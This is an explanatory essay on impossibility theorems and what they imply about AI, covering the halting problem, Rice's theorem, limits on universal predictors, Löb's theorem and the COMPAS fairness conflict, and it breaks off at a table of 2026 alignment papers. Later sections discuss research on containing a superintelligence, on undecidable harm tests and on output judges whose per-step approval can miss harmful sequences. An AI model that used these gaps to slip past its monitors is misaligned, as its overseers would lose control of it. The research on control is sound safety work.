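Chess programs have been stronger than any human for years, so researchers can test how much of a superior player's knowledge people can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many close matches between its internal representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

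They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a direction in the network's internal state. When AlphaZero analyses a position, it chooses one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a v, with most of its entries zero if possible, such that at each step

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's state along the chosen line and z⁻ is its state along a rejected one. Such a v measures something the chosen line has more of than the rejected one. They also reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero was avoiding.

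This produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ones and ones that applied to only a single position. The researchers counted a concept as useful only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not already know it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the network's internal states during AlphaZero's games with its states when it processed grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if the states from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

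Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's solutions, without naming or explaining the concepts, and gave them new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
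| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weak enough for White to give up the queen later for a bishop and a knight. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new to them. One grandmaster called a move in another AlphaZero plan "not natural".

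The evidence that they learned the concepts themselves is suggestive but weak. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because the variation between concepts alone implies one of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but much less certain.

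The researchers also acknowledge that the first round may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. To check for general improvement in the earlier versions of AlphaZero, they trained some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved less. No grandmasters studied random positions, so the experiment cannot show whether the players learned a concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

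If the gains are real, the best human players can learn some ideas from a superhuman player that they could not find unaided. That fits Deutsch's view better than McGinn's. But the selection process favoured concepts that a student could learn from a few examples, so the study was unlikely to find any that people can never learn.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians can sometimes check an answer they could not have found, just as anyone can multiply two primes to confirm that a large number has been factored correctly. OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution is an important test of this, but it will not be an established theorem until mathematicians have validated it.

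Even a complete check would not show how well people understood the proof. A program can verify a fully formal proof line by line without understanding any of it. Mathematicians could better demonstrate understanding by shortening the argument, teaching it to students or applying its ideas to other equations. They have faced a similar gap between checking and understanding since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The proof required checking well over a thousand cases. Georges Gonthier completed a formally verified version in 2005, which removed almost all remaining doubt that the theorem is true, but nobody has yet found a proof short enough to check by hand.

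## Which systems cannot be built for logical reasons?

No program can correctly work out in advance, for every program, whether it will ever show a given ability. More skilled programmers and faster computers would not change this. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which takes any proposed program of this kind and builds a case on which it must fail.

### Will the program ever stop?

A program is a list of instructions that a computer follows one at a time. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 will finish, or halt, but one that keeps adding 1 to a number never will. It can be very hard to tell whether a program will halt. Suppose a program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. More than 250 years later, mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved this,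 so they could not say whether the program would halt.

A program that could always tell whether a program will halt would settle Goldbach's conjecture and many questions like it. Nobody can write such a program, and the proof takes six steps.

1. Suppose somebody has written such a program, H. You give H any program and any input for that program, and H always outputs the correct answer, either "halts" or "runs forever".
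2. A program is a piece of text, so one program can be the input to another, or even to itself. For example, a word-counting program can count the words in its own instructions.
3. Use H to write another program, Q. The input to Q is the text of some program P, and Q runs H to find out what P does when its input is its own text.
4. If H outputs "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", Q stops immediately.
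5. Now run Q on the text of Q. If H outputs "halts" for this case, Q loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", Q stops. H is wrong either way.
6. Apart from H, everything in Q is easy to write. The mistake must therefore be in step 1, and H cannot exist.

A table explains the name of the argument. Each row belongs to a program and each column to the text it receives.

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
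|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | halts | runs forever | halts |
| Program B | halts | halts | runs forever |
| Program C | runs forever | halts | runs forever |
| Program Q | runs forever | runs forever | halts |

Q reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program receives its own text. Its row therefore differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second and from C's in the third. If the table listed every program, Q would differ from all of them. But if H could be built, Q would also be a program and would have to be in the table, so H cannot be built. The same method proves Cantor's theorem about subsets.

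Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the paper never mentions halting. Turing designed his machines to print the digits of a number forever, and proved that no machine can tell which machines will keep printing digits. In the passage that *Three beliefs that lend illusory legitimacy to Cantor's diagonal argument* reproduces, a machine working through a numbered list of machines gets stuck when it reaches its own number, because it has to copy a digit of its own output that it has not yet produced. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because he supplied most of the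 ideas, including the numbering that lets one program be the input to another.

The theorem rules out a single program that is right in every case. People can still settle particular cases, and software tools have proved that certain Windows routines always finish. Programmers can also use only instructions that guarantee a program will finish, such as repeating a step a number of times fixed in advance.

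A universal halting test is logically possible for real computers because their memory is limited. A program on such a machine must either stop or eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle one could wait and see which happens. But the test is practically impossible, because a machine with a million on-off switches has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits, and a program could pass through too many of them before it stops or repeats.

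The diagonal argument doesn't rule out every conceivable kind of machine either. Ord and Kieu's *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* shows that the contradiction arises only when a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A more powerful type, which nobody knows how to build, could decide halting for all ordinary programs without contradiction, but not for machines of its own type.

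### A universal forecaster of abilities

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to any property of a program's results that holds for some programs and not others. This is the obstacle to picking out the minds on Yampolskiy's list of programs. The theorem does not cover facts about how a program works or is written, and many of these are decidable. For example, you can find out whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps, measure its length, or check whether it contains a particular instruction.

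The proof also applies to forecasting what a program will be able to do. Suppose F is a program that takes any other program and outputs whether it will ever play chess at grandmaster strength. Let C be a chess program that plays this well. For any program P and input x, we can write a program T that runs P on x, discards any output, and then starts C. T will play grandmaster chess if P halts on x, and will never make a move if P doesn't. F's output for T would therefore show whether P halts on x, so F could be used to build the impossible program H.

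The same argument works for any other ability that at least one program could have, even if nobody has found or imagined that program. A universal forecaster is therefore impossible for new kinds of ability too. The exception is an ability that no program could have, because a forecaster that always output "no" would be right every time.

Confirming that a program has an ability is easier than confirming that it doesn't. A tester with unlimited time could run the program for one step on the first possible input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on, so that every input eventually got as many steps as it needed. If the program ever showed the ability, the tester would eventually see it, but otherwise the tester would wait forever. People who test for dangerous abilities mostly want to show that a program lacks them, and no general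 method can do that for every program.

A forecaster could avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know", but it would have to do so for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, somebody could add a table with the right answers for them, and the improved forecaster would be the impossible F. We can't tell from the theorem, though, how often "don't know" would be necessary for the programs people care about. T is hard to forecast because somebody deliberately made its chess depend on a question that may be unanswerable. A company that wants predictable software can avoid writing programs like T.

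### Could a forecaster learn instead?

F has to judge a program by reading it, but another kind of forecaster could watch events and learn to predict what comes next. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked for years on an inductive logic, a set of formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such rules could do everything one might want. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be trying to specify a "universal learning machine".

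Suppose a forecaster sees a sequence of zeros and ones and, before each new bit, gives a probability that it will be a 1. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces Putnam's argument to two conditions. The forecaster should eventually learn any pattern that a program could generate, and a program should be able to carry out the forecaster's method. No forecaster meets both conditions, because for any computable forecaster, another program can calculate its probabilities at each step and output a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 50%. The forecaster never learns the resulting sequence, even though a program generated it.

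Laplace's rule of succession, which Wolpert applied to species, is a simple example. It estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of ones among the n bits so far. A sequence defies the rule if each new bit is the one that has the lower probability under the rule, or 0 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
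| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence goes 010101 forever. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit more than a 50% chance. A better forecaster would notice the alternation, but applying the same recipe to that forecaster would produce a different sequence that it could not learn.

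In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asks how complicated a good predictor has to be. He considers predictors that name the next bit outright and have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. If each next bit is the opposite of what the predictor names, the result is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. Making the predictor partly random doesn't help much, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than guessing.

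Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The program for a predictor's defying sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it just adds an instruction to reverse the predictor's output. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore be at least roughly n bits long. If it were much shorter, its defying sequence would have a complexity below n, and the predictor would have to learn that sequence, which it cannot do. Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex its beginning.

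He also proves a limit on finding powerful predictors by mathematics alone. In any consistent formal system, for every n above some threshold, no proof can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, although infinitely many predictors do. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then output the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because a predictor this powerful has no short description. For reasonable choices of system, he puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. He expects that beyond some point people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

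The sequences that require a complex predictor are almost impossible to generate. One short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits a program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. For 200 bits, that allows about 10^60 steps, far more than any computer could carry out. But that predictor would be too slow to be practical, and for any fast predictor there is a sequence it cannot predict that takes little longer to generate than the predictor takes to run.

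In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that does learn every computable pattern, including patterns that involve chance. It combines all computable theories of the data into a weighted average:

M(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Here μᵢ(x) is the probability that theory i gives to the bits seen so far, and wᵢ is the theory's starting weight. The weights are all above zero and add up to no more than 1. Theories that predict well come to dominate the average. Suppose a predictor's penalty for each outcome is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that outcome. Since M(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x), M's total penalty exceeds theory i's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ). If the best theory started with a weight of 1/1,024, M's total penalty would be at most 10 bits higher than that theory's, however long the data went on.

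Putnam's argument implies that nobody can program this predictor. If M were computable, another program could use it to build a computable sequence that M never learned, but M learns every computable sequence. The difficulty is in compiling the list of theories, because some programs look like theories but never finish calculating one of their probabilities, and no program can reliably weed them out. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to get round this with predictors whose probabilities a computer can approach from below, although it cannot determine how close it is. Sterkenburg concludes that a more general diagonal argument defeats this attempt too. Computable approximations can still learn many useful patterns, but none can learn all of them.

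### Forecasts that people want to falsify

A person, unlike a natural process, may deliberately produce the one sequence that defeats a particular predictor. Suppose a forecaster tells you that you will raise your left hand in ten seconds, and you raise your right to prove the forecast wrong. If the forecaster had said "right", you would have raised your left, so neither announcement could have come true. A forecaster therefore cannot announce a correct forecast to somebody who wants to falsify it and can. The forecaster might still have known exactly what you would do, and could have written it down in a sealed envelope.

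The resemblance to Q is not a coincidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Hamkins and Nenu quote, describes the halting proof as a formal version of an old argument against perfect introspection: if you could work out what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could do something else.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person who wants to defy a forecast doesn't need to hear it. If you have the same information and reasoning ability as the forecaster, you can work out the forecast yourself and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that he was assuming you and the forecaster would both have enough time. The forecaster has to work through your reasoning, including your calculation of the forecast, and you have to finish that calculation before you act.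 One of you may have time to finish working through the other's reasoning, but Scriven's argument requires that both of you can. A forecaster who thinks much faster than you do can still predict you, as long as you don't learn the prediction before you act.

Most people who hear forecasts aren't trying to make them false. Suppose announcing p% support for a candidate changes her actual support to 60 − 0.2p per cent, because some supporters stay at home when she looks safe. Announcing 60% would give her 48%, but announcing 50% would give her 50%. Herbert Simon made this kind of point about election forecasts in 1954. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, similarly argues that a prediction of someone's future can allow for the effect of their learning it, since control engineers have methods for dealing with feedback.

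The forecast about your hands had no such solution because you had only two options and always chose the one that wasn't forecast. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites a result on a larger scale, that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy if the people in it know the program it uses.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert extends the argument to devices that nobody is trying to defy. He describes a device by its setup, X(u), and its yes-or-no conclusion, Y(u), where u is the whole history of the universe. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The definition covers a computer that predicts the weather, an instrument that measures it and a record of yesterday's rain.

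For every device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. The simplest is whether its own conclusion will be "no". If it concludes "yes", the true answer is "no", and if it concludes "no", the true answer is "yes".

Wolpert restates this apparent trick as a question about the later state of the universe. In a deterministic universe, all the possible states at noon in which the device's display reads "yes" lead to a definite set of states at midnight. Suppose someone asks the device at noon whether the universe will be outside that set at midnight. If the display reads "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it reads "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. Extra time, more computing power or programming the correct answer into the device doesn't help.

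Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that an intellect that knew the position of everything and all the forces of nature could calculate the entire future. Wolpert says Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, if the intellect is part of the universe it predicts, even if that universe has no chaos or quantum uncertainty.

His theorem about two devices is easier to apply. It requires the devices to be independent, meaning that no setup of one rules out any setup of the other. If A can infer B's conclusion, some setup of A makes its conclusion always match B's. If B can infer A's conclusion, some setup of B makes its conclusion always the opposite of A's. Because the devices are independent, both setups can occur together, and the two conclusions would then have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible. So at least one of the two devices can't infer the other's conclusion. This supports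 the reply to Scriven, since one party may be able to predict the other, but they can't both be guaranteed to predict each other.

*Physical limits of inference* also defines a stronger relation, in which one device can reproduce whatever another would conclude from any setup. No two devices can do this to each other, even if they are not independent. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) repeats this result.

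These limits seldom matter for a particular forecast. Every device has quantities it cannot infer, but Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity, some device can infer it. He accepts that people often care about a limited set of questions, to which the theorem may not apply. For example, a team forecasting whether next year's AI can design a drug doesn't need a device that can answer every question about the universe.

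### Can a system prove that its own proofs are reliable?

A consistent mathematical system that can express ordinary arithmetic also cannot guarantee its own reliability by proving, for every statement S, "if this system proves S, then S is true". This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that if such a system can prove the guarantee for a particular S, it can prove S itself. So if it could prove the guarantee for "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

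The proof uses a sentence L that means "if the system proves L, then S is true". Logicians can construct L by numbering sentences, much as Turing numbered programs.

1. Suppose the system proves L. It can also verify that it has done so, and L says that S follows. It therefore proves S.
2. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. So it proves "if the system proves L, then it proves S".
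3. By assumption, the system has the guarantee "if the system proves S, then S is true". Joining this to step 2 gives "if the system proves L, then S is true".
4. That is exactly L, so the system has now proved L.
5. By step 1, it proves S.

With the guarantee, the system can prove any S it covers, true or false. As Brcic and Yampolskiy put it informally, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness in general. The system may still be sound, and a stronger system may be able to prove that it is. But the stronger system has the same limitation, so mathematicians who use it must at some point rely on a system whose soundness is not proved within that system.

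### A contradiction without self-reference

All the arguments so far apply a system's conclusions to the system itself in some way. Impossibility proofs can also rule out systems without this self-reference, as an example from criminal justice shows.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in the United States by how likely they are to reoffend. It found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar proportions of the people who received it did reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides could be right, and that no adjustment to the program could satisfy both demands.

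Four numbers describe how such a test performs in a group. The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend. The precision, PPV, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the test rates low risk, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. Once you know any three, you can calculate the fourth:

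FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose half the people in one group of a thousand reoffend and a fifth in another group of the same size, and a test has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
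| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The test is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk if they are in the first group. Making the false-positive rates equal would require precision or the miss rate to differ between the groups.

The real groups had closer reoffending rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates had been the same for both groups, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

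Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a related conflict at about the same time, and Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Chouldechova. The conflict has two main exceptions, when the groups have the same base rate and when the test makes no mistakes. Otherwise it applies to a judge, a simple formula or a superintelligence, because it follows from the definitions of the four numbers. The result doesn't determine which kind of equality to give up. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

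### Sorting the impossibilities

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results about AI into five classes, according to what makes the task impossible. Two of these classes are deduction and indistinguishability. Deduction covers limits on what a program or formal system can establish with certainty, and most of the proofs use a diagonal argument. Indistinguishability covers cases where the data no longer contain the necessary information. If you know only that two whole numbers add up to 7, you can't work out which numbers they were, however intelligent you are.

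The best-known results about induction, or generalising from limited experience, are Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems. If every continuation of a sequence of bits were equally likely, the next bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever had come before, so all predictors would do equally well on average. In the actual world some continuations are far more likely than others, so a predictor with suitable assumptions can do better.

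Trade-offs arise when several desirable features cannot all be present together. Examples include the fairness conflict and Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system has all of a short list of attractive properties. The last class, intractability, covers tasks that would take too much time or computing power, which are usually practical limits.

The classes overlap. Brcic and Yampolskiy place Wolpert's inference devices under both deduction and induction. Putnam's argument is about learning, but it also fits naturally in the deduction class because its proof is diagonal. The same is true of the defied forecast.

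| Result | Class | What it forbids | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | Deduction | One program that correctly decides whether any given program will ever show an ability | Correct answers about many programs, and "don't know" for the rest |
| Putnam and Legg | Deduction | A computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, or a short one that learns all sequences up to a high complexity | Predictors that learn wide classes of sequences |
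| Defied forecast | Deduction | A correct yes-or-no forecast announced to someone who wants to falsify it and can | A correct forecast kept secret |
| Löb's theorem | Deduction | A consistent system that proves everything it proves is true | A proof of this in a stronger system |
| Wolpert's inference devices | Deduction and induction | A device that can answer every question about its universe, or two independent devices that can infer each other | A suitable device for any particular question |
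| Fairness conflict | Trade-offs | An imperfect test with equal precision, miss rates and false-positive rates for groups with different base rates | Any two of the three |

Brcic and Yampolskiy also record which results have been proved, including Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem and the fairness conflict. They list Goodhart's law (a measure of success stops being reliable once people aim at it) as unproven, along with the thesis that no code of rules can capture morality in every circumstance. Both may be true, but without proofs they don't give grounds for ruling out any kind of mind as logically impossible.

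## What do impossibility theorems show about AI systems that people might build?

A correct theorem can still lead people to the wrong conclusion about what they can build. The best-known case in AI comes from *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's mathematical study of the simple neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced about ten years earlier.

### One layer fails, two succeed

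A unit in such a network multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. A single unit can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the inputs are a and b and their weights are w₁ and w₂, each row of this table sets a condition on the weights.

| a | b | Exclusive or | Condition |
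|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. The top row requires t to be at least 0, so the sum is also greater than t, which contradicts the bottom row. No weights meet all four conditions, so no amount of training will find any.

A network with two layers can easily compute "exclusive or" for two inputs, a and b, that are each 0 or 1. One unit in the first layer outputs 1 if a + b is above 0.5, so it computes "or". Another outputs 1 if a + b is above 1.5, so it computes "and". The output unit subtracts "and" from "or" and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

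| a | b | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's own theorems were more general. They covered networks in which a fixed set of detectors, each taking input from part of an image, feeds the adjustable unit. Minsky and Papert proved that such a network can compute whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector takes input from the whole image.

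These theorems covered networks with one adjustable layer. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that larger networks of threshold units can compute any logical function if someone chooses the connections by hand. Researchers in 1969 lacked a good way to train the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert added an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and called for research to confirm or reject it.

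Many readers treated that guess as part of the proof. Neural networks went out of fashion for more than a decade, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed, with exclusive or as one of their examples, that backpropagation could train the middle layers. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributes to the error.

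### Four checks

Anyone who meets a claim that a theorem rules out some AI system can ask four questions about it.

1. Does it concern all programs or one? Proofs of undecidability rule out a single method that works for every program. A company usually wants to know about one program, which it wrote itself.
2. Does it need unlimited memory or time? Real computers have neither, so a theorem about ideal machines may not apply to them directly.
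3. Does it demand perfection? A method that sometimes answers "don't know", or makes one mistake in a billion, may escape the theorem and still be useful.
4. Does it bind humans equally? If so, it gives no reason to think that machines will fall short of people.

The conflict between measures of fairness in criminal justice applies to real systems. It holds for each imperfect test separately, doesn't assume unlimited resources, and applies to human judges too. But it concerns exact equality, so two groups with nearly the same reoffending rate can still have nearly the same error rates. Many claims about verifying AI depend much more on their assumptions.

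### Can we tell whether a program will do harm?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016 preprint, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a machine that runs a program on a description of the world and acts on the output. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it run otherwise. They prove that no general strategy exists by reusing the same construction that rules out a universal forecaster of chess ability, replacing the chess program with a routine for harming humans. The routine runs only if some other program halts first, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem.

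The proof is correct, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is itself pessimistic about keeping AI contained, notes that it succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs, such as those engineers verify for train scheduling, won't help with epidemics or climate change. They expect a superintelligence to be able to simulate any program and take in the state of the world. Even for a single machine like that, no method can give the right answer for every input. Its owners could still limit how long it runs on each input, which would make the question decidable.

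They illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When they wrote their paper, no one had proved whether about 40 of the programs with five internal states ever stop, though researchers believed that they ran forever. The general problem is undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case and had a computer check the proof.

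The theorem also applies only to perfect control strategies, which never stop a harmless program. Reviewers who block every program they can't prove harmless will block some harmless ones, but they can avoid approving a harmful one. They would certainly reject the program in the proof, which contains a routine for harming humans, without working out whether that routine ever runs.

The same limit applies to people. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with pencil, paper and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. So no method can determine, for every possible set of instructions, whether an obedient clerk will eventually carry out a harmful one. Employers cope with this by controlling which instructions they give.

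None of this makes containment likely to work. The proof assumes a precise definition of harm, and writing one may be harder in practice than anything the theorem covers.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox disputes this use of the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He builds a separate formalism for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has one. One possible reason is that the theorem covers only a program's results, and two programs that both output "open valve 3" may do very different amounts of harm if only one is connected to a chemical plant.

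Fox concludes that deciding whether a system has such traits is not necessarily impossible, which is weaker than showing how to do it. The result about harm can also be proved directly from the halting problem, so it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

### Building from parts that somebody has proved safe

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can decide for every possible AI whether it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. But they point out that engineers can start with operations proved to have some property and combine them in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, each guaranteed to have that property.

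The simplest example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might output 1.3, which can't be a probability. If the last step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, the output will always be between 0 and 1 whatever the rest of the network does, so we can prove this without understanding the network.

The same idea works for more complicated properties if a program can check each output. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always finishes. The program then checks the output, and if it fails, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. This takes far less computation than checking every possible input in advance, because a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs.

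Melo and colleagues see two difficulties. The first is writing the judge, because somebody has to turn human values into a program that approves or rejects outputs. The second is that a program that calls a language model repeatedly, as AI agents do, may never finish, and a judge that approves each output separately has not approved the whole series. They propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, so that its behaviour is at least decidable. Steps that each look harmless could still add up to something harmful before the counter runs out, unless the judge can evaluate the whole series. Their method gives guarantees only for properties that somebody can state precisely.

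### Accuracy, trust and a program that calls its judge

A 2025 result does better on some of the four checks. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The paper defines these three qualities as follows.

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
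- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system, A, is used to check whether programs always halt, and assume for simplicity that A itself always finishes. We can then write a program G that runs A on G's own code. G loops forever if A's output is that G always halts, and stops if A gives any other output.

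1. If A answers that G always halts, G loops forever and A has made a false claim. An accurate A will never give this answer.
2. G therefore stops.
3. If A answers that G doesn't always halt, that is false too. The only accurate answer left is "don't know".
4. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and prove that G halts. They have solved a problem that A can't.

This is the halting proof with a human observer added. Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version in which A may run forever or answer at random. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help for long, because somebody can write a new G that queries the retrained system.

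The result also holds when time is limited. Suppose the limit is a million steps, and a program runs A on itself and stops as soon as A answers that it will not stop within the limit. If A gives that answer after a thousand steps, the program stops almost immediately, so A is wrong. To be accurate, A therefore has to answer "don't know" unless it uses nearly all of the million steps. A person who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time, because it would do so only if A gave a wrong answer.

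A related theorem shows that a similar limit applies even when answers can be approximate. It covers systems that always finish and either give a probability that a program halts, accurate to within 25 percentage points, or answer "don't know". For each such system, there is a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time, but the system must always answer "don't know" about it.

It is less clear what the result shows about people. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, so someone who suspects that A occasionally makes mistakes has no proof. A could not safely make the same assumption about itself, because it would then conclude that G halts, give that answer and be wrong. Löb's theorem puts a similar limit on formal systems. But another AI that trusted A could solve the problem as easily as a person could. The advantage comes from being outside A, and humans have it only because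 G queries A rather than them.

The theorem also depends heavily on its definition of human-level reasoning, under which a single failure disqualifies a system, even one that outperforms every mathematician on every other problem. An accurate person would also fail if they couldn't follow a proof that some specialist had found. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions could avoid the result and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A system might also be accurate and reason at human level, provided that nobody assumed it was accurate. So the theorem doesn't rule out any level of practical ability.

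### Three claims from 2026

More recent papers make broader claims about AI alignment. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure can certify alignment both quickly and without error. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the problem to systems that rewrite themselves. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), from Hector Zenil's research group, goes further and claims to prove that misalignment is inevitable.

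| Work | Standing | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
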